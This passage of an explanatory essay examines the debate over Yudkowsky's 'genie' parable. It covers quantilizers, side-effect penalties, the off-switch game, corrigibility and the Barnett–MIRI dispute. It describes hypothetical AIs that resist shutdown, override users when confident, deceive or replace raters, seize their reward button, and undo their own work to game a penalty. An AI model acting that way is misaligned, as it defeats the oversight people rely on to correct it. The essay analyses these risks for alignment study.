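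Keeping the top fraction q raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q. If every action a has some hidden harm c(a) that is never negative, then

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. *Explained simply quantilizers* adds the converse, that only quantilizing guarantees that average harm stays within a fixed multiple of the base level whatever the true goal is.

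This is the 1/p factor from the plain wish. A pump that resets every future in which the mother stays inside selects from the top 30.01% of futures, so it behaves like a quantilizer with q = 0.3001 and the prior as its base distribution. Unlike a quantilizer's designer, the pump's user can't choose a base distribution they trust and has to accept the prior.

We can use the fire example to see what happens as q shrinks. Suppose the goal is to get the mother as far from the building as possible, and a trusted distribution of rescue attempts leaves her inside 69.99% of the time, gets her out safely 30% of the time and causes an explosion 0.01% of the time.

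| Fraction kept (q) | Mother outside | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 30% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.02% |
| 0.3001 | 100% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |

A modest amount of selection, from none to q = 0.3001, gets the mother out every time and adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the risk of an explosion. Further selection only moves her farther away, until at q = 0.0001 the explosion is the only outcome left.

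Random choice can also help when the sensors are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in a state where the signal is faulty. The paper proposes a quantilizing agent, which instead picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 1,000 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and ten of them have a true reward of zero, this agent gets an average true reward of at least 0.891 in the most favorable environments. The bound can be much weaker in other environments, including those where the agent can spend only a small part of its time in states with high observed reward.

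### Where the guarantee runs out

Quantilizers protect best against rare mistakes. Suppose one in ten human rescuers injures people by carrying them out too roughly, and the designer forgot to score roughness. If rough rescuers are also the fastest, a quantilizer that scores speed with q = 0.1 may choose only rough rescues. *When to use quantilization* addresses this by assuming that people may forget some possible failures but will not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That is plausible for a fire crew writing its own instructions, but less so for habits the crew no longer notices.

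The guarantee can also fail when a system makes many decisions in a row. *Explained simply quantilizers* mentions trading on the stock market day by day, where the decisions may be correlated. Suppose a crash requires one particular trade on each of ten days, and human traders make that trade a tenth of the time. If they choose independently each day, the chance of a crash is one in ten billion. But if the trade makes up the top tenth of the ranking every day, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it every day, and the crash is certain. If a designer instead quantilized over complete ten-day plans, the chance of a crash would be at most one in a billion. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to chains of decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently, but it assumes that the costs are independent.

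Even for a single decision, somebody has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. It also warns that a designer can adjust q in a way that seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the fire example, someone who measured only distance would see steady improvement down the table. *Embedded Agency* also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents.

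*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilization probably gains little, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the distribution it starts from to the extent that it is more powerful. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a simple way to choose from the top thousandth is to generate about a thousand candidates for every decision.

The fire example suggests that this is too pessimistic for some jobs, because power and danger do not always grow by the same amount. With q = 0.3001, the chance of getting the mother out and the chance of an explosion both rise 3.3 times, but the chance of rescue goes from 30% to 100% while the chance of an explosion stays below 0.05%. The tradeoff is much worse when the base distribution almost never contains a success. If competent people cure a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer has to select by a factor of a billion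 to cure it reliably, and the guarantee then allows harm to increase by the same factor.

All of this depends on a trustworthy base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. Nobody can write down the probability of every reasonable way to rescue someone from a fire. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling from a model that predicts what people would do, such as a language model before any reinforcement learning. The designer would then have to trust the model's predictions, including those about the rare plans that score highest.

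## Can a wish be safe without containing all of morality?

A quantilizer makes a short wish safer by limiting how hard the machine searches. Researchers have also tried giving the machine a smaller job, penalizing it for side effects, and making sure a person can stop it. Yudkowsky himself worked on giving the machine a smaller job, and some of what he wrote about it is hard to reconcile with his claim that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

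### Smaller jobs

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked how to build an AI that can "paint all cars pink" without going on to fill the universe with pink cars. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything people can, and a task-based AGI carries out short-term goals that its users give it.

*Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes the case for task-based AI. Such an AI can complete each order with a bounded amount of effort and gains nothing from doing more. The opposite is a *Sovereign*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. Explaining "cure cancer" to a task-based AI, including that the patients should survive, might be simpler than describing everything people value. The article still describes this improvement as a step from "impossibly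 difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argues that people are not on course to meet even a very low standard of safety. In the MIRI-hosted edition, he writes that he would accept a powerful AI that completed some decisive engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for exact human values or for certainty.

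He also separates two routes to that result. One is a Sovereign that pursues exactly what people would want on reflection and so needs no supervision. The other is a *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down even though its goals differ from theirs. Yudkowsky thinks neither is achievable for now, but he attributes only the first problem to the complexity of human values. He thinks the second route fails because accepting correction conflicts with how a capable planner pursues almost any goal.

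This qualifies the 2007 sentence. If a corrigible AI could be safe enough without wanting exactly what people want, then a wish does not in principle have to contain all of human morality, and the main obstacle is something else. The sentence still applies to a Sovereign and to an Outcome Pump with no limits. The essay makes an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, but this does not cover a task-based AI, which people want to be powerful enough to cure cancer.

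The simplest way to limit the pump is to limit its resets, for example to twenty. If an ordinary rescue has a 30% chance on each run, a limited pump set only to get the mother outside still gets her out safely 99.9% of the time. If the nearest fire crew is half an hour away and an explosion is more likely than a rescue, the limited pump nearly always shuts off without doing anything. It causes an explosion about 0.2% of the time, compared with 91% for an unlimited pump.

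The limit requires no knowledge of human values, but in the second case it protects everyone except the mother, who is still inside. *AGI ruin* calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and gives a sponge as an example of something very safe. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes the general approach as not running a dangerous search at all, rather than trying to make sure it returns the right answer. He warns that this is harder than it looks. More power helps with almost any task, so designers would have to block the incentive to gain it in many places, and a system can often work out a forbidden skill from more general ones.

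The user also has to specify what counts as finishing the job. If the user wishes only for their mother to be outside, her dead body on the lawn satisfies the wish. One research problem Arbital lists is having an AI learn a narrow concept from examples, so that a system shown several burritos makes something very similar. A system shown a hundred rescues might rule out the explosion because it resembles none of them. The people who chose the examples would still have relied on their values, even if nobody wrote down why explosions are bad.

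### Charging for side effects

Another approach is to leave the goal alone and subtract points for everything else that changes. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called *relative reachability*. It compares how easily the machine could reach every possible state from where the world is now and from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the machine had done nothing. It then penalizes the machine for each state that has become harder to reach. The penalty is large for breaking a vase, because no later action can make it whole again, and close to zero for moving a chair, because the machine can move it back.

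Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli replaced states with goals in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their method gives the machine a set of auxiliary goals that it is not supposed to pursue, and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them. The adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

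R is the reward for the real task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the machine could do on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer chooses λ, which sets how heavily side effects count. In small simulated worlds, this method produced cautious but effective behavior even when Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random.

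The formula scores actions, but the pump selects whole futures, so this version of the fire example uses a rescue robot instead. The robot's auxiliary goals are to deliver a parcel to the mother tomorrow, deliver one to the neighbors, and drive down the street. The figures below are invented, and each plan is scored as a single action.

| Action | Mother | Neighbors | Street | Total change | Penalty (λ = 1) |
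|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary rescue | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.42 |
| Explosion | 0 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 0.68 |

If the robot earns 1 point for getting the mother outside by any means, it chooses the ordinary rescue without needing to be told that explosions are bad, because the rescue scores 0.58 and the explosion scores 0.32.

But the rescue also has a large penalty, all of it for saving the mother's life. She would probably have died if the robot had done nothing, so keeping her alive is a big change. If λ is above about 2.4, the robot leaves her in the building. Killing her in the explosion adds only one point to the penalty, because she was unlikely to survive anyway, so the penalty mostly protects the neighbors and the street.

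If the main task is scored badly enough, the method can fail at every value of λ. Suppose the user rewards distance, so that the explosion earns 10 points and the rescue still earns 1. The robot then blows up the building if λ is below about 14.6 and does nothing if λ is higher, so it never carries out the rescue.

Penalizing only losses, as relative reachability does, would help here. The rescue would incur no penalty, and any λ above about 13 would make the robot choose it even with the distance score. But gains in power would incur no penalty either. A robot could take control of the city's traffic lights or disable its own off switch without making anything harder for itself to reach, which is a good reason to penalize increases as well.

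The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the robot compares the world with how it was before the task started, it is penalized for every change since then, including changes other people make, so it has a reason to stop them. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had never acted avoids this, but can give the robot a reason to undo its work. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off and break unless a machine removes it. The machine takes the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Similarly, the robot in the fire example would carry the mother out of the building and then return her to it.

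Both teams deal with this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the mother is outside, doing nothing leaves her there. But if the robot has already opened a gas valve by mistake, doing nothing now leads to an explosion, so preventing the explosion counts as a side effect. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety when the robot is carrying someone down a burning staircase.

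A successful penalty would produce the kind of AI that Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes, one whose goals give it no reason to carry out larger-scale plans. Such a penalty might need much less information than a full account of human values, but somebody would still have to decide which changes count and how large the side effects of saving a life may be. In the example above, a rescue that left the mother badly traumatized would incur no extra penalty, because she could still receive a parcel.

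### Asking first and accepting correction

A person watching could notice that the mother is traumatized, or object to a plan before the machine carries it out. Arbital lists this as an advantage of task-based AI, which can ask its user questions before and during a job if it recognizes when something is ambiguous.

The Outcome Pump's Emergency Regret Button is also a way to object, but a poor one. Suppose that only 1% of possible futures contain a good rescue, and that the user would be alive and able to press the button in 99% of the bad ones. The pump resets the futures in which the user presses it, leaving the 1% with a good rescue and another 0.99% in which things went badly and the user could not press. The button greatly improves the chance of a good outcome, from 1% to about 50%, but the chance of a disaster is still about even.

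One commenter on the essay proposed requiring a password from a satisfied user. This would rule out futures in which the user is dead, but not those in which something has deceived the user or changed what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a better arrangement in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot tries to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. Suppose it has a rescue plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Carrying out the plan without asking is worth −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan and the user stops it only when it is bad, the average is 6. In general, when U is the plan's value to the user and the user judges it correctly,

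E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so letting the user decide is never worse than acting or switching off. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because a press gives it useful information about the plan. The pump treats a press only as something to avoid.

This depends on the robot being uncertain and the user being fairly reliable. If the user makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time, asking is worth 2.5, still better than the alternatives. But if the robot becomes 90% sure that the plan is good, acting without permission is worth 7 and asking is worth 6.25. A robot that reasons this way will override the user when it is confident enough, even if its confidence is misplaced.

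In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky objects that the people who give the feedback are part of the world the machine acts on. An AI can get high ratings by doing good work, but also by deceiving or replacing the raters. Even honest raters make predictable mistakes, and an AI that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn those mistakes too. He also argues that an AI working toward almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". If shutdown were rewarded, the AI would instead try to get people to shut it down. According to MIRI's edition, MIRI researchers looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would allow shutdown without seeking it, and failed to find one.

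The comments under Arbital's article contain a long dispute, apparently between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, over how much of this a machine could learn by predicting people. Christiano imagined a genie that is safe because it consults its user, then changed it to ask only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of the user's answer. He argued that this version would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or the original genie would have failed too. He added that its predictions need not be subtle, since it would be unlikely to predict that the user would give an order that obviously led to the user's own death.

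Yudkowsky worried that the user would approve a harmful plan by mistake. An AI that searches for proposals the user is likely to approve may find one that kills the user, even if it correctly predicts the approval. At the fire, the robot might propose to "clear the ground floor quickly", and the user might agree without realizing what this involved. Christiano conceded that something might go wrong if the AI optimized its plans to avoid objections, but he thought a sensible design should never do this.

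They also disagreed about which problem was easier. Yudkowsky thought an AI could learn to avoid unnecessary effects, and to report large ones for a person to check, far more easily than it could learn all of human value. Christiano doubted that designers could define such effects without predicting what the user would call harmful. The robot example partly supports Christiano, because a penalty defined without reference to harm would count saving the mother as a side effect. But Yudkowsky's proposal also had the AI report large effects, and a user who saw the mother's survival in the report would approve it immediately.

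Deference therefore reduces how much a machine has to know about values, because the person makes many of the judgments. The machine still has to know whom to obey, when to ask, and what counts as an honest description of a plan. The person's own values also matter more. Arbital warns that a task-based AI may tempt its users for as long as they use it. A machine that accepts every correction would also obey a user willing to sacrifice the neighbors.

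### "Do what I should wish for"

In 2007, Yudkowsky considered only one short wish safe: "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". It can be short because the genie already contains the values. The same words would be useless to the Outcome Pump, which has nothing that corresponds to "should".

Developers now write something like this for language models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that relies more on judgment than on rules. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect a person's unstated standards. Anthropic generally gives words such as "good" and "wise" no special definition in the constitution, and means whatever people ordinarily mean by them. Leaving the words undefined would make no sense in instructions for a machine that had not already learned them.

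Anthropic relies on other safeguards as well as Claude's values. Claude's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create biological weapons, and generally puts safety above Claude's other ethical judgments. Safety here means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape. Anthropic presents this priority on safety as insurance, since people could still correct Claude if training had given it bad values. Good values, in turn, are meant to limit the damage if Claude stopped accepting correction.

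Microsoft puts more weight on control. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) covers the company's own models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that the code takes priority over users' preferences and particular tasks, and sets absolute limits on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes. The code also forbids models from using deception or collusion to escape human control. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), and Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027.

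*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, reported another rule, which requires a model to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Anthropic's constitution similarly tells Claude that reporting that it cannot do a task is much better than subverting a safeguard. Either rule would give a rescue robot at the fire an acceptable way to stop, which the pump lacks.

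Both companies still depend on the model to understand a great deal. Suppose the robot can reach the mother only by breaking the lock on a neighbor's gate. Most people would break it without hesitating, and the neighbor would almost certainly agree. Now suppose the robot has to disable a safety valve on the gas main instead. Both plans bypass a barrier that someone put there on purpose. A rule against working around safeguards fits on one line, but the robot can't apply it correctly without knowing what the lock and the valve are for, who would be harmed without them, and when a person would want an exception.

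## Was the argument about understanding or about motivation?

Since 2023, much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's essay has been about whether his argument concerned an AI knowing what people want or acting on that knowledge. These are different problems, since a robot could know exactly what the safety valve on a gas main is for and disable it anyway.

Readers have found at least three claims in the essay. On the *comprehension reading*, machines will not understand what people mean. On the *specification reading*, people cannot write down a function that captures what they mean, or extract one from another source. On the *motivation reading*, a machine can understand people perfectly and still not be motivated to do what they want.

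Language models are evidence against these claims to different degrees. A model that can explain why nobody should blow up a burning building with a person inside is strong evidence against the comprehension reading. It also weakens the specification reading if someone can use its answers as a score. It barely weakens the motivation reading until someone lets the model act, and even then it may not weaken it much.

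### What the text supports

The text gives little support for reading the argument as one about comprehension. The pump has no mind and doesn't take requests in English, so nothing in the story could misunderstand the user. Yudkowsky blames the wish: "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." He also expects cleverer genies to be worse, because they can find plans that neither he nor the reader would think of, whereas more intelligence would help if the problem were poor comprehension.

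Some readers still took the essay this way. One commenter proposed wishing that the genie would interpret wishes as the wisher does. Another asked how the genie could know the wisher's answer to every question of interpretation. A third compared the problem to delegating work to colleagues who don't share one's assumptions. The mistake is understandable, because Yudkowsky begins with wishes that people wrote in English and introduces the pump only afterward.

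The specification reading fits much better, because the user's whole difficulty is knowing what to enter. Yudkowsky writes that the message needed to describe all the judgments a person would make has a finite but not small length.

The motivation reading is harder to find in the essay, because the pump never disregards its instructions. But the genie that Yudkowsky would "just run" at the end must share "the same values that led you to make the wish", and merely knowing those values would not be enough.

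To see how much of the motivation reading this supports, suppose the pump also contained a predictor that could work out how the user would judge any future.

| Version of the pump | What it selects for | Result at the fire |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor, as in the essay | Distance | Explosion |
| Predictor that nobody can consult | Distance | Explosion |
| Predictor that gives a score when asked | Distance | Explosion |
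| Predictor's score entered as the future function | Predicted judgment | Rescue, if the predictor is right about the futures the pump can reach |

If nobody can consult the predictor, the machine's understanding of the user makes no difference. A predictor that outputs scores provides the usable function that people lack on the specification reading, but the mother is saved only if the user enters those scores as the future function.

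The essay therefore supports half of the motivation reading: knowledge of human values is not enough, because the machine must also use those values to select outcomes. The essay does not argue for the other half, that people may not know how to make a machine select for what they choose. The pump pursues whatever goal the user enters.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In September 2013, Rob Bensinger published "The genie knows, but doesn't care," an essay whose title became a slogan in the dispute. He was answering Richard Loosemore, who thought the machine in these warnings could not exist.

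Loosemore argued that a machine too confused to tell "maximize human pleasure" from "put everybody on a dopamine drip" would also be confused about most other subtle things, such as which end of a weapon to point at an enemy. He concluded that such a machine would never have become powerful. Bensinger spelled out the natural next step, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand an instruction to be friendly, so its designers would only have to give it one.

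Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand people, possibly better than they understand themselves, but argued that understanding an instruction does not make a machine care about it. In his account, programmers first write a "seed", a simpler AI that later improves itself, and must set its goals before anything smarter than they are exists to advise them. If they get the goals slightly wrong, the finished superintelligence will see the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

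Bensinger replied that an instruction to adopt better values, once the seed AI is smart enough to find them, also has to be in the code, along with some criterion for what counts as better. If the criterion is a little off, the AI will give itself the wrong values. Similarly, if someone built an Outcome Pump to maximize the mother's distance from the burning building and hoped it would pursue her welfare once it learned what mothers are, it would switch only if that increased the distance.

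He also doubted that teaching the seed to understand what people mean was a shortcut. Meaning might be ten thousand separate problems instead of one, and language might turn out to be messier than ethics. He added that intelligence can improve step by step because the world rewards a machine for being right, but nothing in the world similarly rewards correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

This is a good answer to Loosemore, whose argument shows that a dangerous machine would know a lot, but not that its knowledge would determine its goals. But Bensinger's case depends heavily on the machine getting its goals before its understanding, and language models largely reverse that order. Pretraining gives a model a workable idea of what a rescue is, and post-training then shapes what the model does, while people can still retrain it or switch it off. A commenter made this point in a 2024 reply to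 Yudkowsky, noting that machines had acquired understanding before they became lethally capable, so developers could now make that understanding a training target. The commenter warned that a machine might hit the target either by actually caring or by deception.

A comment on Bensinger's essay had described such a machine. It behaves morally so that a person will press its reward button, until it can outwit that person and seize the button.

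### Barnett's challenge

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people began asking whether MIRI should admit that alignment was easier than it had thought. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) said that it should, for a reason many of his readers missed. He stated in a notice at the top of the post that he was not claiming MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand human values.

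His subject was *value identification*, the problem of obtaining a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. People could enter an outcome into such a function and learn whether it is good. A machine that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie about what it knows or keep silent.

Barnett collected earlier statements from MIRI to show that it had considered this problem difficult. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares then divided the critical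 work into designing a process that learns the right objective and making sure that the machine's search is correctly connected to that objective.

Barnett also reinterpreted Bensinger's slogan. The genie in that essay cares about the goal its programmers wrote and pursues it exactly. It is indifferent only to what they intended. Bensinger was therefore warning about bad specifications too, and anyone who cites his slogan to show that MIRI only ever worried about motivation leaves out a good part of his argument.

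Barnett then argued that GPT-4 was real progress toward finding an objective. It generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people intended instead of what they literally asked. He expected, and was willing to bet, that models would soon be able to judge whether an outcome was good about as reliably as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about maximizing human value, or that a good objective function would by itself make a machine pursue it.

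He guessed that MIRI had been too pessimistic because its writers expected machines to master language only just before they matched people in general capability, which would be too late to use that mastery for alignment. In 2010, Yudkowsky had applauded the line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

The historical part of this case is strong for MIRI in 2016 and 2017, though one of the sources Barnett cites complicates it. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI wrote that nobody could plausibly write out an operator's full intentions for a machine. It compared this to recognizing cats in pictures, where programming a rule is hopeless but a system can learn from examples. So MIRI already expected that machines would need to learn values from data. In the same passage, it warned that a system smart enough to figure out the intended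 goals might still not pursue them. Barnett's evidence about GPT-4 was also informal, drawn from everyday experience with the model rather than an experiment.

### The replies from MIRI

Bensinger replied that MIRI's case had never depended on machines being bad at language. He granted that the Outcome Pump is bad at it, but said that a pump that could hold a good conversation would still need the right content in its goals. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability to arrive before machines matched people at science in general, and that this was a reason to revise some of their ideas about AI. But he said the early arrival of this ability would make alignment look easy only to someone who had thought poor language skills were a big part of the difficulty. If MIRI had believed that, he said, it should be easy to find somebody there saying so.

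This disposes of the comprehension reading, but Barnett had already rejected that reading himself.

Soares tried harder to engage with Barnett's point, but said he could only half see it. He proposed several versions of it, using the example of a woman in labor who needs to get to the hospital in a car with a flat tire, and Barnett accepted one. In that version, people can extract values from human data with less work than Soares had expected, so one part of alignment, picking something worth optimizing for, is easier than he had thought. Soares estimated that this part was less than a fifth of the whole problem.

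His main objection was that answering such questions is not the hard part of that fifth. A machine may know that somebody should call 911 and still have no concept that would stay good if a powerful search optimized for it as hard as possible. He recalled Yudkowsky describing how a machine might test whether its goal was what people value or only what they approve of. It could build something that looks good to people but isn't, and see whether they rated it highly. They would, and the machine would conclude that its goal was approval.

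Barnett answered that if ordinary people can single out what is worth optimizing for, GPT-4 nearly could too. Soares denied that people can do this, at least directly and in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimizer. He thought careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing at something that would work out the answer, although a short pointer may only move the difficulty elsewhere.

Barnett and Soares had a real disagreement about what makes a function good. Barnett thought it had to match human judgment about as well as another person would, while Soares thought it had to keep matching when a search looks for high scores wherever they occur. The 2007 essay supports Soares, because distance from the building also agrees with human judgment about most rescues and fails mainly when the pump selects hard for it. The *Fantasia* talk supports Barnett, because Mickey's broom fails in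 a case that any adult, and GPT-4, would judge correctly. Researchers can test how well a model's judgment holds up under optimization, but neither man offered a test.

A year later, Barnett had not changed his mind, but he regretted his wording and thought it had been a mistake to frame the post as a reply to MIRI. He restated the point without the history of who had claimed what. Around 2015, AI safety theorists commonly imagined that programmers would give a general AI a fixed goal, perhaps as a formula in Python or C++, and that it would follow this goal to a disastrous extreme. Language models, by contrast, usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

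### Yudkowsky on his own essay

In February 2024, Yudkowsky wrote beneath the essay that it was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences before the system, given enormous power, would deliver what people want. He used "13,333 bits or whatever" as a stand-in for the amount and said that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would be approximately the same problem. He was making no claim in the essay about how hard it is to get the information in. As far as its argument goes, he wrote, this might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

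That many bits would fit in about 1.7 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 300-word email, so the work need not be large. Yudkowsky cares that the bits end up in the machine's preferences and not merely in its beliefs. A machine needs only beliefs to predict what people would say about the mother, and he said his 2007 self would have found it obvious that a superintelligence could do this. That was also why he wrote about an Outcome Pump rather than an AI that kept making wrong predictions about people.

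By his own account, the essay is about specification, not the distinction between knowing and caring, which he had tried to cover elsewhere. This is easy to overlook because his defenders often appeal to that distinction. He places the difficulty of making a superintelligence care in a larger argument, of which the essay is one step.

Barnett and a commenter called cubefox both thought that Yudkowsky had answered the wrong claim. Language models don't only know what people want, but also mostly carry out instructions as intended. Barnett suggested, as the charitable interpretation, that Yudkowsky had never expected this kind of trouble until machines were far more capable than GPT-4, and asked him at what level it would begin. For example, would it contradict his theory if a model about as able as the top one percent of people at long computer tasks generally did what people meant and let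 them shut it down? The question was reasonable, because if a prediction doesn't state the level at which trouble begins, good behavior from machines below that level can't disprove it.

In 2024, models sometimes failed to carry out even very simple instructions. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the writer Gwern described asking ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that doesn't rhyme. It kept producing rhymes, even though it could correctly identify the rhyming words when asked. An older model with little or no post-training wrote an unrhymed poem about pizza without difficulty. Gwern concluded that post-training had hidden an ability that ChatGPT still had. Another commenter thought that ChatGPT wasn't smart enough. Its success rate rose from zero to about half during 2024. This harmless failure is a useful example because the model seemed to understand the request but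 did something else.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He pointed out that the example is not literally about an AI, and that he would have used one if he had wanted to describe something AIs could not do. The essay's point was the *algorithmic complexity* of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a person's judgments. This mattered to the larger argument because it affects how complex a goal people need to instill in a superintelligence.

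The note is right about comprehension. The missing English interface and the blame that Yudkowsky places on the wish are better evidence for this than the absence of an AI, since a parable can be about AI without containing one. At least one early commenter assumed that the lessons about genies were supposed to apply to AI. Yudkowsky denied that the example was about what AIs can't do, but in the same note he connected its lesson to superintelligence. A review beneath Barnett's post therefore overstates his denial in calling it implausible to deny that the essay is an AI parable.

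### Is "outer alignment" an anachronism?

Barnett replied to the note later in 2024. He repeated that he had never attributed the comprehension claim to MIRI, and described the problem in the essay as one of *outer alignment*, which is whether the goal that designers specify captures what they want. *Inner alignment* is whether the trained machine actually pursues that goal. Barnett thought that if people had a transparent function that reliably rated states of the world, designers could connect it to an AI, and outer alignment would be much easier than the essay suggested.

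Yudkowsky objected to the term as "both ahistorical and unYudkowskian", because someone else invented it years after he wrote the essay. He also objected to the plan, arguing that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist as some physical thing. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI can also score well by drugging the person or taking over the button. Barnett was more optimistic. He thought checking work is usually easier than doing it, and that people could use other tools to help them supervise the AI and stay in control.

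Barnett has the better case on vocabulary. People often describe old texts in newer terms, and this term describes the fire accurately, because the pump pursues the specified goal perfectly and the goal is wrong. But the term also implies that designers can solve the problem in two separate parts, and Yudkowsky said he did not see a clear division. His button example is meant to show why, since a score that looks correct on paper may become a different goal once a machine can interfere with whatever produces it. However, Soares drew a very similar division in his 2017 talk, so the idea was familiar at MIRI.

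A bystander pointed out that Yudkowsky and Barnett were largely arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky kept defending the narrow claim that a simple physical condition, such as a distance, will not express what a person wants. Barnett was criticizing the larger argument that MIRI had used the essay to support, especially in 2016 and 2017, and had not disputed the narrow claim. He confirmed that he didn't think the parable was wrong.

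### Two meanings of "human values"

Another reader of Barnett's post suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". In this reader's view, Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked about their values or what they would do in various situations, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after something like ideal reflection. Yudkowsky calls a version of this *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. GPT-4 could do fairly well on the first meaning. To do well on the second, a machine would need to come up with new moral ideas, which the reader thought was about as hard as making original scientific discoveries. The reader was also unsure whether the second meaning was coherent.

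The 2007 essay contains material for both readings. Anyone can say they would rather have their mother rescued unhurt than badly burned. But Yudkowsky also asks whether a frozen head is a person and how much a chimpanzee is worth, questions to which many people have no settled answer. In 2008 he wrote that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain, and would need full-fledged moral arguments to decide them.

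In that 2008 passage, he called the real problem "one of communication", meaning that people have to convey the boundaries of a category such as "good" even though no set of training examples can fully define them. This is a claim about specification, and it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that MIRI's writers only ever thought the difficulty lay in making a machine care.

Barnett responded to the two meanings by arguing that a task-based AI, which Yudkowsky had recommended building first, doesn't need the ideal kind. This seems right for the burning building, because a rescuer can carry a living woman down the stairs without first resolving the status of frozen heads.

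A commenter on the 2007 essay had made a related argument, that the judgments hardest to predict are also the least important. In the commenter's example, a genie must choose between a 200-year life with a 20% chance of a painful death and a 201-year life with a 21% chance. It may well choose wrongly, but the wisher would hardly mind. The wisher would mind being turned into a fungal colony, and that preference is very easy to predict.

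This works when the wisher finds the options nearly equal. It doesn't work for frozen heads, where people are unsure because they lack a settled view, and where a mistake could matter a great deal if a machine applied it to everybody. The gap between the two meanings is therefore small for a rescue but could be very large for an AI that decides what the long-term future should contain.

Soares used the ideal meaning when Barnett asked him for a prediction. He did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data from before 1991, to come up with something like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this was only tangentially a test of the relevant ability. It also tests originality in moral philosophy. Barnett had not claimed that GPT-4 had such originality, and few people would pass the test.

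### Where the dispute had moved by 2025

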